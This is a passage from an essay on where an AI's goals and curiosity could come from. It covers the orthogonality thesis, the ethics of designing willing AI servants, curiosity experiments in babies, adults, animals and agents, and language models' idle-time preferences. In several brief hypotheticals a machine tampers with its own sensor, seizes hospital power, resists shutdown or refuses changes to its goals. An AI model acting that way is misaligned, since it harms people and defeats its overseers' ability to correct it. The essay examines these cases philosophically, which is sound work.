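Deutsch also points out that people able to think as we do lived for hundreds of thousands of years with almost no innovation. He believes their cultures trained children so thoroughly to seek rewards and avoid punishments that nobody aspired to anything new. He infers that forcing a mind's creativity in one direction makes it worse at dealing with unforeseen difficulties. But we know very little about how those people raised their children, and small, scattered populations might explain much of the slow progress. Deutsch accepts that population size matters, but he thinks other things have mattered more, since ancient Athens was innovative despite being tiny compared with the rest of the world.

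His second step, that goals are ideas open to improvement, is more convincing, and a blank machine shows why. Its builders have to give it a goal that doesn't depend on knowledge of physics. Suppose the goal is to keep the bright light overhead for as long as possible. The machine later learns that the light is a star, that it sets because the Earth turns, and that a lamp would produce much the same reading on its sensor. It now has to decide whether to pursue sunlight, any bright light or just the reading, and so whether to follow the Sun around the world, buy a lamp or tamper with the sensor. The original goal doesn't settle this, because its builders didn't draw these distinctions when they wrote it.

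Bostrom allows that an agent may need to translate its goal when its picture of the world changes. This translation involves a good deal of choice, but the agent is choosing among versions of the goal it already had. Nothing in the process would lead it to adopt an unrelated goal, such as playing chess.

### What standard could it use to choose a first goal?

Häggström points out that you need a criterion to judge whether one goal is better than another, and that a mind's present goal supplies it. A mind without a goal has nothing to judge by. It could pick a goal at random, like the indifferent machine that picks a book by its place in the alphabet, but we wouldn't ordinarily say it had chosen what matters.

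Deutsch could answer that nobody derives a new theory from a prior standard either, and that a mind could guess at goals and criticise them as it does explanations. Criticism would eliminate some goals, such as those that contradict themselves or depend on a false belief, but "collect electricity" and "count beetles" would both survive. Observations can refute a theory of the tides, but they could not refute the goal of counting beetles unless the machine already cared about something else.

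The machine therefore can't choose its first wants, which must come from something else, such as its builders or chance. Ours came from evolution. Babies start out wanting milk and warmth, and some grow up to want other things, such as to study beetles. If choosing your own goals means revising the ones you were given, people plainly do it, and so could a machine. This fits Deutsch's account of continually improving objectives. But it gives the machine's builders more influence than his argument suggests, because the machine would begin by judging its goals with the wants they gave it.

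### Which minds would learning produce?

According to the orthogonality thesis, a highly intelligent machine could have the goal of counting beetles, but the thesis doesn't establish how likely a learning process is to produce such a machine. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes a "switcheroo" in which people defend the modest claim about possible minds, then rely on a stronger one and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. That is a fair criticism of some arguments, though Bostrom and Armstrong both state the limits of their claims.

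*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts "logical orthogonality", the claim that a highly intelligent mind devoted to making paperclips is possible. It rejects "empirical orthogonality", the claim that such a mind is a plausible result of realistic training, competition and self-modification.

*Of Machines and Monkeys* draws on the philosopher Nick Land, whom it quotes rejecting the idea that "values are transcendent in relation to intelligence". Land thinks that intelligence brings its own values with it. Almost any agent has some use for survival, resources and greater intelligence, and he thinks these are the only final goals that matter. He says nature has only ever produced final values by exaggerating something useful. He also argues that a mind devoted to becoming more intelligent will defeat one that holds itself back to serve an outside goal. Land calls the drive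 to become more intelligent the will-to-think. A machine that had this drive but no human knowledge would study whatever improved its ability to learn, and would see a refusal to learn as deliberate stupidity.

Human curiosity gives Land's first argument some support, since curiosity seems to have begun as a means and become an end. But people also value music, jokes and their grandchildren, so a want that begins as a means can become an end other than the pursuit of intelligence.

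His second argument depends on how much an outside goal holds a mind back. A machine that wants paperclips has its own reasons to become more intelligent, but it has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics improves. Suppose that effort means its resources grow by a factor of 1.98 a year while a rival's double. After 69 years it would have half as much as its rival, so even a 1% handicap could decide a long competition. But the machine could avoid almost all of this loss by putting off thinking about paperclips until the competition was over.

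Competition doesn't always favour intelligence, either. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain. In any case, the machine in the library has no rivals, so if it wanted only to count beetles, no cleverer machine would replace it.

*Artificial Will* traces the disagreement to the is-ought distinction, the principle that facts alone don't tell you what ought to be the case. It says that believers in orthogonality deny that intelligence has any basic drives because they think asserting such drives means deriving values from facts, and it turns to Nietzsche for an alternative. But the claim that every intelligent mind wants to think is factual, and a single intelligent mind that didn't want to think would refute it. You can believe in orthogonality because you think such a mind could exist,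 without taking a position on the is-ought distinction.

Survival is a simpler candidate for a universal goal. In *The Value Alignment Problem*, Bruiger (2021) argues that the only true agents are systems that produce and maintain themselves, as living things do, and that such a system has its own existence as its only final goal. Anything else, such as a chess program, has only the goals of its programmers. This would make the orthogonality thesis false for every true agent. But living things often act against their own survival. A honeybee usually dies when it stings a mammal, and a father may run into a burning house to save his daughter. Bruiger accepts that people pursue goals contrary to what he regards as their final goal, but if the father gives up his life for his daughter, it's hard to see what makes survival his final goal.

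### Could it discover what it ought to want?

A machine might also change its goals because it realized they were wrong. Kant thought that a rational being who understood what morality required would have a reason to do it, whatever else it wanted. If the same is true of machines, a sufficiently intelligent one might give up a goal such as counting beetles because it understood that morality required something else.

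Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that warnings about superintelligent machines use "intelligence" in two senses. In the claim that a machine could escape human control, the word means general intelligence, which covers everything people can think about, but in the claim that a machine could have any goal, it means only skill at reaching a given goal. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a machine that surpassed us at everything should be able to as well.

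They illustrate this with an adult playing chess against a small child. She may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy themselves, and let the child win. In doing so, she considers whether winning matters as well as how to win. Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo. To be dangerous, it would have to think about more than the board, for example, "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off". They ask why a machine that could think this couldn't also think that some things are more important than winning at Go, and they consider it arbitrary to draw a line between these two thoughts.

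Häggström replied within a few months that the machine could consider that thought without concluding it was true. Greater intelligence makes you less likely to believe false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If the machine takes "more important" to mean "leads to more wins at Go", it will correctly conclude that nothing is more important than winning. He adds that people may revise their goals so readily because, unlike such a machine, they don't clearly know what their final goals are.

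That answer is good for a machine whose goal somebody has written down, but weaker for one whose goals grew out of learning, because it might be as unsure as we are about what it wanted. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors raised another difficulty when he asked Häggström why a superintelligent machine couldn't realise that preserving ecosystems is a better goal than making paperclips. Häggström answered that if the machine switched for that reason, making paperclips had never been its final goal, and it must have wanted to make them only until it found something worthier. This answer means that no such change of goal could count as evidence against him, and he admits that his reasoning is a little circular.

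He also describes what would have to be true for morality to change the machine's mind. Suppose it wants electricity, and the easiest way to get more is to take it from a hospital.

- It must be an objective fact that taking the electricity is wrong.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to discover this.
- An agent that knows it must be moved to act on it.

Häggström calls the combination a tall order, since philosophers dispute all three conditions. The last is especially demanding, because many people know they ought to give more to charity but don't, and some seem not to care. Some philosophers reply that people who don't care haven't fully understood, but this may define full understanding as little more than being moved to act.

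Bostrom thinks orthogonality could still be true even if any fully rational agent would be moved, because a machine could plan brilliantly without being fully rational in that sense. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future normally except that he never minds what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. This may well be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning.

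A machine that discovered the true morality might still have motives quite unlike ours. Häggström recalls another of Bostrom's examples, in which pleasure is the only thing of value. The machine would then have strong moral reasons to convert as much matter as possible into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which would not be human brains.

A machine might also have more than one possible final goal, but still only a limited number. Häggström credits Armstrong with the suggestion that we think of a machine's goal as moving through a space of possible goals while the machine reflects. Orthogonality suggests that the goal could settle almost anywhere in that space, while convergence on a single true morality would leave only one place to settle. There might instead be a few dozen such places, with the machine's initial goals determining which one it reaches, or the goal might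 never settle.

### Would it be wrong to build a mind that can't stop playing chess?

Deutsch thinks setting out to build an AGI that had no choice but to play chess would be as wrong as raising a child who could never decide what to do with his life. The machine would be a kind of slave, he says, and morally entitled to rebel. He doesn't worry about today's programs in this way; giving humiliating tasks to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, might be weird but wouldn't harm it.

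The main reply is that a machine that loves chess and gets to play it all day has no grounds for complaint. The philosopher Steve Petersen made the best-known case for this view in "The Ethics of Robot Servitude" (2007) and "Designing People to Serve" (2012). He argued that it could be permissible to design people, artificial or organic, who by nature want to do work we find unpleasant. We didn't choose our first desires either, and we don't usually think evolution wronged us by making us like sugar. Petersen's servants would differ from slaves because they would be doing what they most wanted to do, not working against their will.

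Deutsch's comparison with a child also has a weakness. A child raised to be incapable of choosing has lost something, because the same child could have grown up free. But the chess-playing AGI might never have existed with any other desires, because if its builders had made a freer machine, it would arguably have been a different one.

Critics answer that a machine's contentment proves little if someone designed it to be content. In a 2020 essay on the ethical design of AI, Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza discuss a conscious space probe that wants nothing more than to fly into the Sun for its makers' benefit. They argue that if a machine deserves as much moral consideration as a human being, its designers should give it self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than the ones that suit them. Bartek Chomanski (2019) blames the designers. He grants that their servants might be better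 off existing, and might even count as autonomous, but thinks that anyone who builds people to be obedient shows the vice of manipulativeness. More recently, Adam Bales has argued that designing willing servants would violate their autonomy.

Schwitzgebel and Garza's proposal is the best answer to Petersen. Builders have to give a blank machine some initial desires, and they can hardly wrong it just by doing that, but they can choose whether to let it revise them. Adding this ability later would be harder. A machine that loved chess above everything would probably refuse the ability to lose interest in chess, because it would expect to play less.

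## How closely would its motivation resemble a human's?

A machine whose builders let it revise its desires might come to want much the same things as people do, or things no person has ever wanted. Curiosity is the easiest human motive to compare with a machine's, because psychologists have tested whether people's curiosity follows the same rules that engineers use to reward machines.

### What holds a baby's attention

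Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed 42 babies, aged seven and eight months, a series of animated boxes. Each box opened and closed repeatedly, sometimes revealing a toy. Some toys appeared every time, some hardly ever, and the rest somewhere in between. An eye-tracker recorded when the baby looked away. A simple statistical model estimated how surprising each event would be to someone who had seen everything the baby had.

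If a toy has appeared ten times in a row, the model assigns an 11 in 12 chance to its appearing again. Another appearance then carries about 0.1 bits of surprise and an empty box about 3.6, so a machine that sought surprise would prefer the empty box. The babies tended to look away from both very predictable and very surprising events. They were most likely to keep watching at around 1.25 bits, the surprise of an event with a 42% chance of happening.

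The effect in that experiment was small and only just statistically significant, but it was much larger in a second experiment, with 30 babies and three boxes on the screen. Neither experiment shows why babies have this preference. They may avoid very surprising events because there is little to learn from them or because they are hard to take in. Kidd and colleagues also mention that the pattern could come from the basic way nerve cells respond.

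Babies' tastes seem to change as they grow. *Edge structure influences infants’ and toddlers’ engagement with natural scenes* (2026) reports that the number of edges in a picture, a rough measure of its complexity, affected how long older babies looked at it but had no clear effect on younger babies or toddlers.

### How adults choose what to study

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), 382 adults each took 250 turns guessing what cartoon monsters like to eat. On each turn, the player picked one of four monster families. In the easiest family, one visible feature, such as the size of the monster's flame, determined the answer. The second family added an irrelevant feature, and the third required players to combine two features. In the fourth, the answers were random.

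About half of the players could do as they liked, and they spent 33% of their turns on the easiest family and 23% on the random one, where there was nothing to learn. The other players were told to learn as much as possible about all four families, and they expected a test. Trying hard to learn led many of them to the random family, which took up 37% of the group's turns, more than any other.

To find out what people were following, Ten and colleagues fitted a formula to each player's choices:

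$$U_i=w_{PC}\times PC_i+w_{LP}\times LP_i$$

*U* is how attractive family *i* is to the player. *PC* is the share of the player's last 15 guesses about that family that were correct, and *LP* is learning progress, measured as the change in that share between the earlier and later guesses. The *w*s are weights that differ from person to person. For more than 70% of players, the full formula explained their choices better than either term alone.

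Some players mainly followed progress, while others mainly sought out families where they were getting a lot wrong. Those who followed progress spent less time on the random family, and 64% of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who sought difficulty.

Adults therefore seem to combine something like the rule Schmidhuber proposed for machines with at least one other, and novelty may also matter. Poli, Meyer and colleagues found in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* that people stayed with a source of information longer when they were making more progress. Their choice of the next source depended on how much progress they expected and how new it looked.

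A machine that calculated the value of information would count the time and effort of getting it against that value. Human curiosity may not work that way, since *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) reports that expected effort doesn't affect how curious people are. Someone can be very curious about a question and still decide that answering it takes too much effort.

Humans have no single exact setting that a machine could match, because the weights vary widely between people. *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* (2024) links some of the variation in how people explore to personality. These experiments cover only an hour or so of someone's life, so they provide little evidence about why a person would study beetles for 40 years.

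### Can a bee want to know something?

Many animals investigate things that are no use to them, although they can't say what they want to know, as an adult human can. The philosopher Nagel (2023), in *Natural curiosity*, asks whether creatures with such simple minds can want knowledge for its own sake.

Rats that have gone 24 hours without food will explore fresh bedding before they eat from an open bowl. Octopuses handle plastic toys as often when full as when hungry. Monkeys will give up juice to learn the result of a gamble early, even though they can't use the information. They give up the most when the odds are closest to even.

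People do similar things. In one experiment, volunteers spent four minutes alone with a box of pens, some of which gave a painful shock when clicked. On average, they clicked 4.2 of the pens that might shock them, 1.7 of the pens they knew were harmless, and 1.0 of the pens they knew would hurt.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers objects to calling animal curiosity a desire for knowledge. He argues that to want something, you need some concept of it. A bee may have concepts of food and home, but it has no concept of knowledge, because it has no concept of its own mind. In his view, a lost bee is curious about where the hive is. A signal meaning "not known" keeps the bee searching, but the bee isn't looking for a change in its own mind.

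Nagel compares curiosity to thirst. Cells in an animal's brain detect the concentration of salts around them, and the animal drinks. Thirst serves to keep the body hydrated, but the animal doesn't have to understand hydration. She thinks surprise works in much the same way. Animals find it rewarding, and they learn when their expectations fail, so an animal that seeks surprise will gain knowledge.

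This explains well how a simple mind could have a drive that leads to knowledge. It is less clear that the animal wants knowledge, since the machine at the lottery desk also seeks surprise and learns nothing. Nagel says random static isn't really surprising, because nobody has particular expectations about it. But she accepts that an agent able to produce chance events for itself may get stuck, as people sometimes do when they flip through television channels.

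She can reply that rats seek surprise because seeking it brought their ancestors knowledge, so knowledge is the aim even when the drive fails to produce it. That reply doesn't apply to a blank machine, which has no ancestors. If engineers copied the rat's circuit into it exactly, the machine would want surprise, not knowledge, unless the engineers' purposes could take the place of natural selection.

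Nagel thinks a mind can gain knowledge without being curious. AlphaZero was trained only to win, and it came to know a great deal about chess. But a chess game produces a result fairly soon. Rewards are much rarer in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where random play reaches the first one about once in 500,000 attempts. AlphaZero's successor MuZero, which was rewarded only for points, scored nothing after a million rounds of training, while an average person scores about 4,700. Food and mates are also hard to find, which Nagel thinks is why curiosity helps animals survive.

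### Children, adults and machines in the same game

Most experiments on curiosity offer only a handful of choices. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) put people and machines in a much richer environment, a slightly simplified version of Crafter, the survival game in which the empowerment-seeking agents built their shelters.

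The people were 26 children, mostly about nine years old, from a museum in the San Francisco Bay Area, and 24 young adults from the Berkeley campus. They watched a short video about the buttons and then played for up to 20 minutes. Nobody gave them a goal, and the screen showed no score. The researchers also trained one kind of agent to seek varied situations, another to seek the edge of familiar territory, and a third using a reward for staying alive and unlocking the game's achievements. A fourth kind acted at random.

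The researchers calculated three quantities for each player. Entropy was the variety of situations the player had been in. Information gain was how much new experience each action brought, with less credit for repeating an action in the same situation. Empowerment was how much predictable influence the player had discovered, added up over those situations.

| Measure | Adults compared with agents | Children compared with agents | Did people with more of it achieve more? |
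|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Higher | Higher or about the same | Yes |
| Information gain | Higher | Higher | Not consistently |
| Empowerment | Higher | Lower than two of the trained agents | Yes |

In both people and trained agents, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety may be the better guide at first, and control once the player has seen most of what there is.

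The largest difference was in speed, as the agents needed more than 100 times as much experience as people to do about as well. Adults also explored better than either kind of curious agent on every score the researchers used. The agent with a reward for achievements came closest to the adults and matched their average number of achievements per game. Children unlocked fewer achievements than adults but gained just as much information. Some children stopped playing while they were still making rapid progress, which a machine rewarded for learning progress wouldn't do.

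The results don't establish that entropy and empowerment drive people, because anyone who plays well will score highly on both. The researchers counted a changed inventory as a new situation, so making a pickaxe would probably raise a player's entropy and empowerment even if all she wanted was the pickaxe. None of the trained agents sought empowerment, so the experiment also couldn't show whether an agent that did would play more like a person.

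The people also had relevant prior knowledge. Among the children, 92% had played video games before and 77% had played something like Minecraft. Someone who already knows that trees give wood and that skeletons are dangerous can explore faster than a machine without having a better kind of curiosity.

Language may have helped the children too. The researchers recorded what some of the players said to themselves, and the children talked about twice as much as the adults. Among the ten children who talked enough to analyse, those who more often stated a goal, such as "I need meat!", unlocked more achievements. Asking themselves questions showed no such link. Ten is a very small group, and eager players may both state more goals and unlock more achievements. If talking does help, a blank machine would lack this help until it had invented or learned a language.

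### Which kind of curiosity suits which world?

Experiments on people have supported several accounts of curiosity, including novelty, surprise, information gain, learning progress and empowerment. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this variety arises because the best thing to be curious about depends on the environment you are in.

The researchers simulated agents that started with no knowledge of their surroundings and gave each agent one of six curiosity rewards. Most of the worlds had 100 places, linked by corridors and rooms. Some worlds had a room that was easy to fall into and hard to leave, others had a room with exits to everywhere, and in others the agent's actions had partly random results. They measured how quickly the agents found every place, how accurately they learned what their actions did, and how evenly they kept visiting the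 whole world.

In a world arranged in a single line, with many routes back to a trap, agents that sought rarely visited places were among the best explorers. When the same number of places branched like a tree, those agents became some of the worst at finding everything, because they headed for places they had seldom visited and passed over doors they had never tried. Agents that sought information did well in most worlds, but they wasted time in the traps trying every available action. Agents that sought surprise lingered where results were random.

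Empowerment-seekers explored badly everywhere. They assumed that actions they hadn't tried would have unpredictable results, so they expected to be powerless in unfamiliar places and stayed where they were. People playing Crafter don't seem to have this trouble, perhaps because they expect an unfamiliar tool to be useful. Whether the same drive makes a mind adventurous or timid could therefore depend on what that mind expects of the unknown.

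An equal mixture of novelty and information gain came close to the best result on all three measures across 135 types of world. This gives engineers some reason to build that mixture into a machine even if they aren't trying to copy people. The machine would then share some of our curiosity because it faces problems similar to ours. But these worlds were tiny, and the agents could remember every place and action in them.

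### A short life and a brain that nobody can copy

If curiosity solves particular problems, a mind with different problems may need less of it. Gwern Branwen develops this argument in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*.

His main example is a kitten that trips over its own paws as it tries to pounce. An adult cat that hunted like that would starve, so the kitten practises while missing won't make it starve. It has to practise because nobody can copy a trained cat's brain into a kitten, and a cat's genes can't hold everything its mother learned. Engineers could train one network and copy it into every new robot cat. The network would need only seconds or minutes to adjust to its new legs, so the robot cat would have no use for play.

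By the same reasoning, Gwern argues, an animal benefits from curiosity only if its world contains something new that isn't too unpredictable to learn, and if the animal can remember what it finds and act on it. It must also live long enough to gain more from learning than it loses, which would help explain why the young are more curious than the old.

A machine that expected to run for centuries could have more reason than a human to study difficult subjects, but less at stake in choosing among them. A woman who trains as a surgeon at 25 has 40 years to use what she learns, and at 70 she would have much less reason to start. The machine would always have enough time to make the effort worthwhile. But the surgeon also gives up becoming a violin maker, while the machine could do that next, or have a copy do it now. Her choice partly determines who she becomes, whereas the machine might be deciding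 little more than the order in which it learns things.

The blank machine begins alone, without our data or a trained mind to copy, so it lacks some of the advantages Gwern describes and is at first closer to the kitten than to the robot cat. But it might be able to save a copy of itself before trying something dangerous, which would give it much less reason than the kitten to be afraid.

Gwern recommends that robots practise in simulation. Such practice has the same purpose as play, because it lets a learner fail without much harm. But he gives good reason to doubt that the learner has to enjoy it.

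### A body to keep alive

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio think a mind with no body to look after would lack something important. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they start from homeostasis, the work living things do to keep conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within safe limits. On their account, feelings are how a creature experiences how well this work is going, and they make events good or bad for the creature. An ordinary robot pursues goals that engineers gave it but has nothing at stake itself. Man and Damasio propose building robots from soft, easily damaged materials, with sensors throughout, so that the robots' survival would depend on what they did.

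Whether Man and Damasio are right that a machine needs a fragile body to care depends on what caring means. If it means preferring some outcomes and acting on that preference, a machine can do it without such a body, as AlphaZero does when it gives up a rook to help it win. If caring means feeling that something matters, AlphaZero's behaviour can't settle whether it cares about chess, and Man and Damasio could be right that it doesn't. But then their claim is about what a machine would feel, and two machines could choose to read the same books even if only one of them felt anything.

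Gwern rejects the idea that bodily drives are universal, and points out that GPT-4 did very well without them. GPT-4's success shows that a system can be capable without having a body to maintain, but it isn't good evidence about where motives come from, because GPT-4 learned from text written by people with bodily drives.

A bodily need could still change how a machine spends its time, because such needs can be satisfied. Suppose one machine wants as much electricity as possible, and another only needs to keep its battery between 40% and 80%. The first never has enough, so it has no time to study anything that doesn't help it get more. The second is free most of the time. If it also had a drive to investigate, it might play with whatever it found, as a well-fed octopus does. Without another drive, it would probably do nothing until its battery needed charging.

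### Other people

Humans depend on each other for longer than almost any other animal. Many of our motives, including the wish for praise, the fear of looking foolish and the pleasure of passing on news, make little sense without other people. Even our curiosity is largely about each other. Nagel (2023), in *Knowledge and surprise*, notes that listeners say "oh" more than once a minute in ordinary conversation, usually to signal that they have just learned something. She wonders whether people explore what others know the way rats explore a maze.

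Some people who write about brain-like AI think these motives don't need a separate explanation. They argue that hunger and thirst subside after a meal, so these drives can't train a brain all day. Most of the training must come from general drives such as curiosity and empowerment. A baby constantly hears speech, learns to predict it, then discovers that making similar sounds gets results. Later the child learns that other people are the most useful things to influence. On this view, social status is influence over what others think and do. An AGI with the same general drives could therefore come to want many of the things we want.

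This view gets a little support from the robot that took up vocal exchanges with another robot because it could learn the most from them. Critics of the view reply that general drives wouldn't lead a mind to take an interest in people in particular. A purely curious mind might spend forever studying the colours of pebbles, or a simple computer program that keeps generating more complicated patterns. They think babies must also have an inborn attraction to human voices and faces.

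The two sides disagree less about the blank machine than they seem to. Even those who expect AGI to share human values generally expect it to learn them from human data. General drives could produce an interest in status only if there were other minds to impress. In a library with no people, a machine with exactly our general drives would have nobody to talk to and no reason to feel ashamed.

The evidence from children who grew up without society is much too poor to prove that an isolated human is no cleverer than an ape, though writers sometimes cite it as proof. In the most famous case, a missionary in India claimed to have taken two girls from a wolves' den in 1920. The case rests on his account, and later investigators concluded that he had made much of it up.

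The children in two better-documented cases seemed to differ in curiosity. Victor, a boy of about 12 who came out of the woods near Aveyron in France in 1800, seemed to take little interest in anything except food. Jean Itard, the doctor who taught him, wrote that he barely reacted to a pistol shot but turned round when he heard someone crack a walnut. Genie, a Californian girl whose father kept her shut in a room until 1970, when she was 13, was eager to explore and wanted to know the word for everything she saw. Nobody knows whether Victor had a disability before he was abandoned. Genie had been beaten and starved of attention, so her case involves abuse as much as isolation.

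Research on orphanages is far more reliable, though it answers a narrower question. In Bucharest, Charles Nelson and colleagues randomly assigned 136 young children to foster care or continued institutional care. At four and a half, those assigned to foster care had an average IQ of 81, compared with 73 for the others. Human children evidently need attention from adults to develop well. The study doesn't show whether another kind of mind would need it, or what the children would have been curious about if they had been alone.

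### What language models do when they have nothing to do

Some of language models' preferences look remarkably human, even though the models have no childhood, hunger or fixed lifespan. In 2025 the computer scientist Stefan Szeider gave six leading models a memory and a program that kept them running, but no task. Over 18 runs, their behaviour fell into three patterns. Some models invented projects and carried them out, some ran experiments on their own thinking, and some wrote about what kind of thing they were. Some models followed the same pattern in every run.

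Anthropic found preferences in Claude Opus 4 too. In tests it published when it released the model in May 2025, the model consistently avoided harmful tasks when choosing between pairs of tasks. Anthropic also let two copies of the model talk to each other without a set subject, and in at least 90% of the conversations they soon turned to consciousness or their own existence. Also in 2025, Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung compared what several models said they liked with what the models did when they could choose topics or move around a virtual space. The two often matched, though more closely in some models than in others, and rewording the questions could change the answers.

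So these preferences aren't just random answers, and some predict behaviour. But at least three explanations for them have nothing to do with intelligence as such.

The most obvious explanation is imitation, since people have written an enormous amount about wondering who they are, and a good deal about machines that wonder the same thing. Developers then train the model to behave like a particular kind of assistant, so a preference for helpful and harmless tasks is to be expected in a model trained to be helpful and harmless. The set-up also matters, because a character in a story who was given a memory, a notebook and permission to do as it likes would start a project or begin to reflect.

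Anthropic says it didn't deliberately train Claude to have those conversations about consciousness, but they could still come from imitation or from side effects of other training.

Szeider's results also fit badly with the idea that intelligence leads to particular interests. If it did, models of similar ability should have spent their free time in similar ways, whichever company trained them, but they didn't. Even if they had, that would have been weak evidence for the idea, because the companies train their models on much of the same text.

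Talkie, the model trained only on text from before 1931, could provide a partial check. If it spent its free time differently from a modern model of similar ability, the difference in training text would be the most likely cause. If it also turned to the nature of consciousness, that wouldn't show that intelligent minds are drawn to the subject, because people were writing about it long before then. Agents that have never seen human text, such as those in Crafter, could better show which interests arise without it, but so far their environments have offered only a few dozen things to take an interest in.
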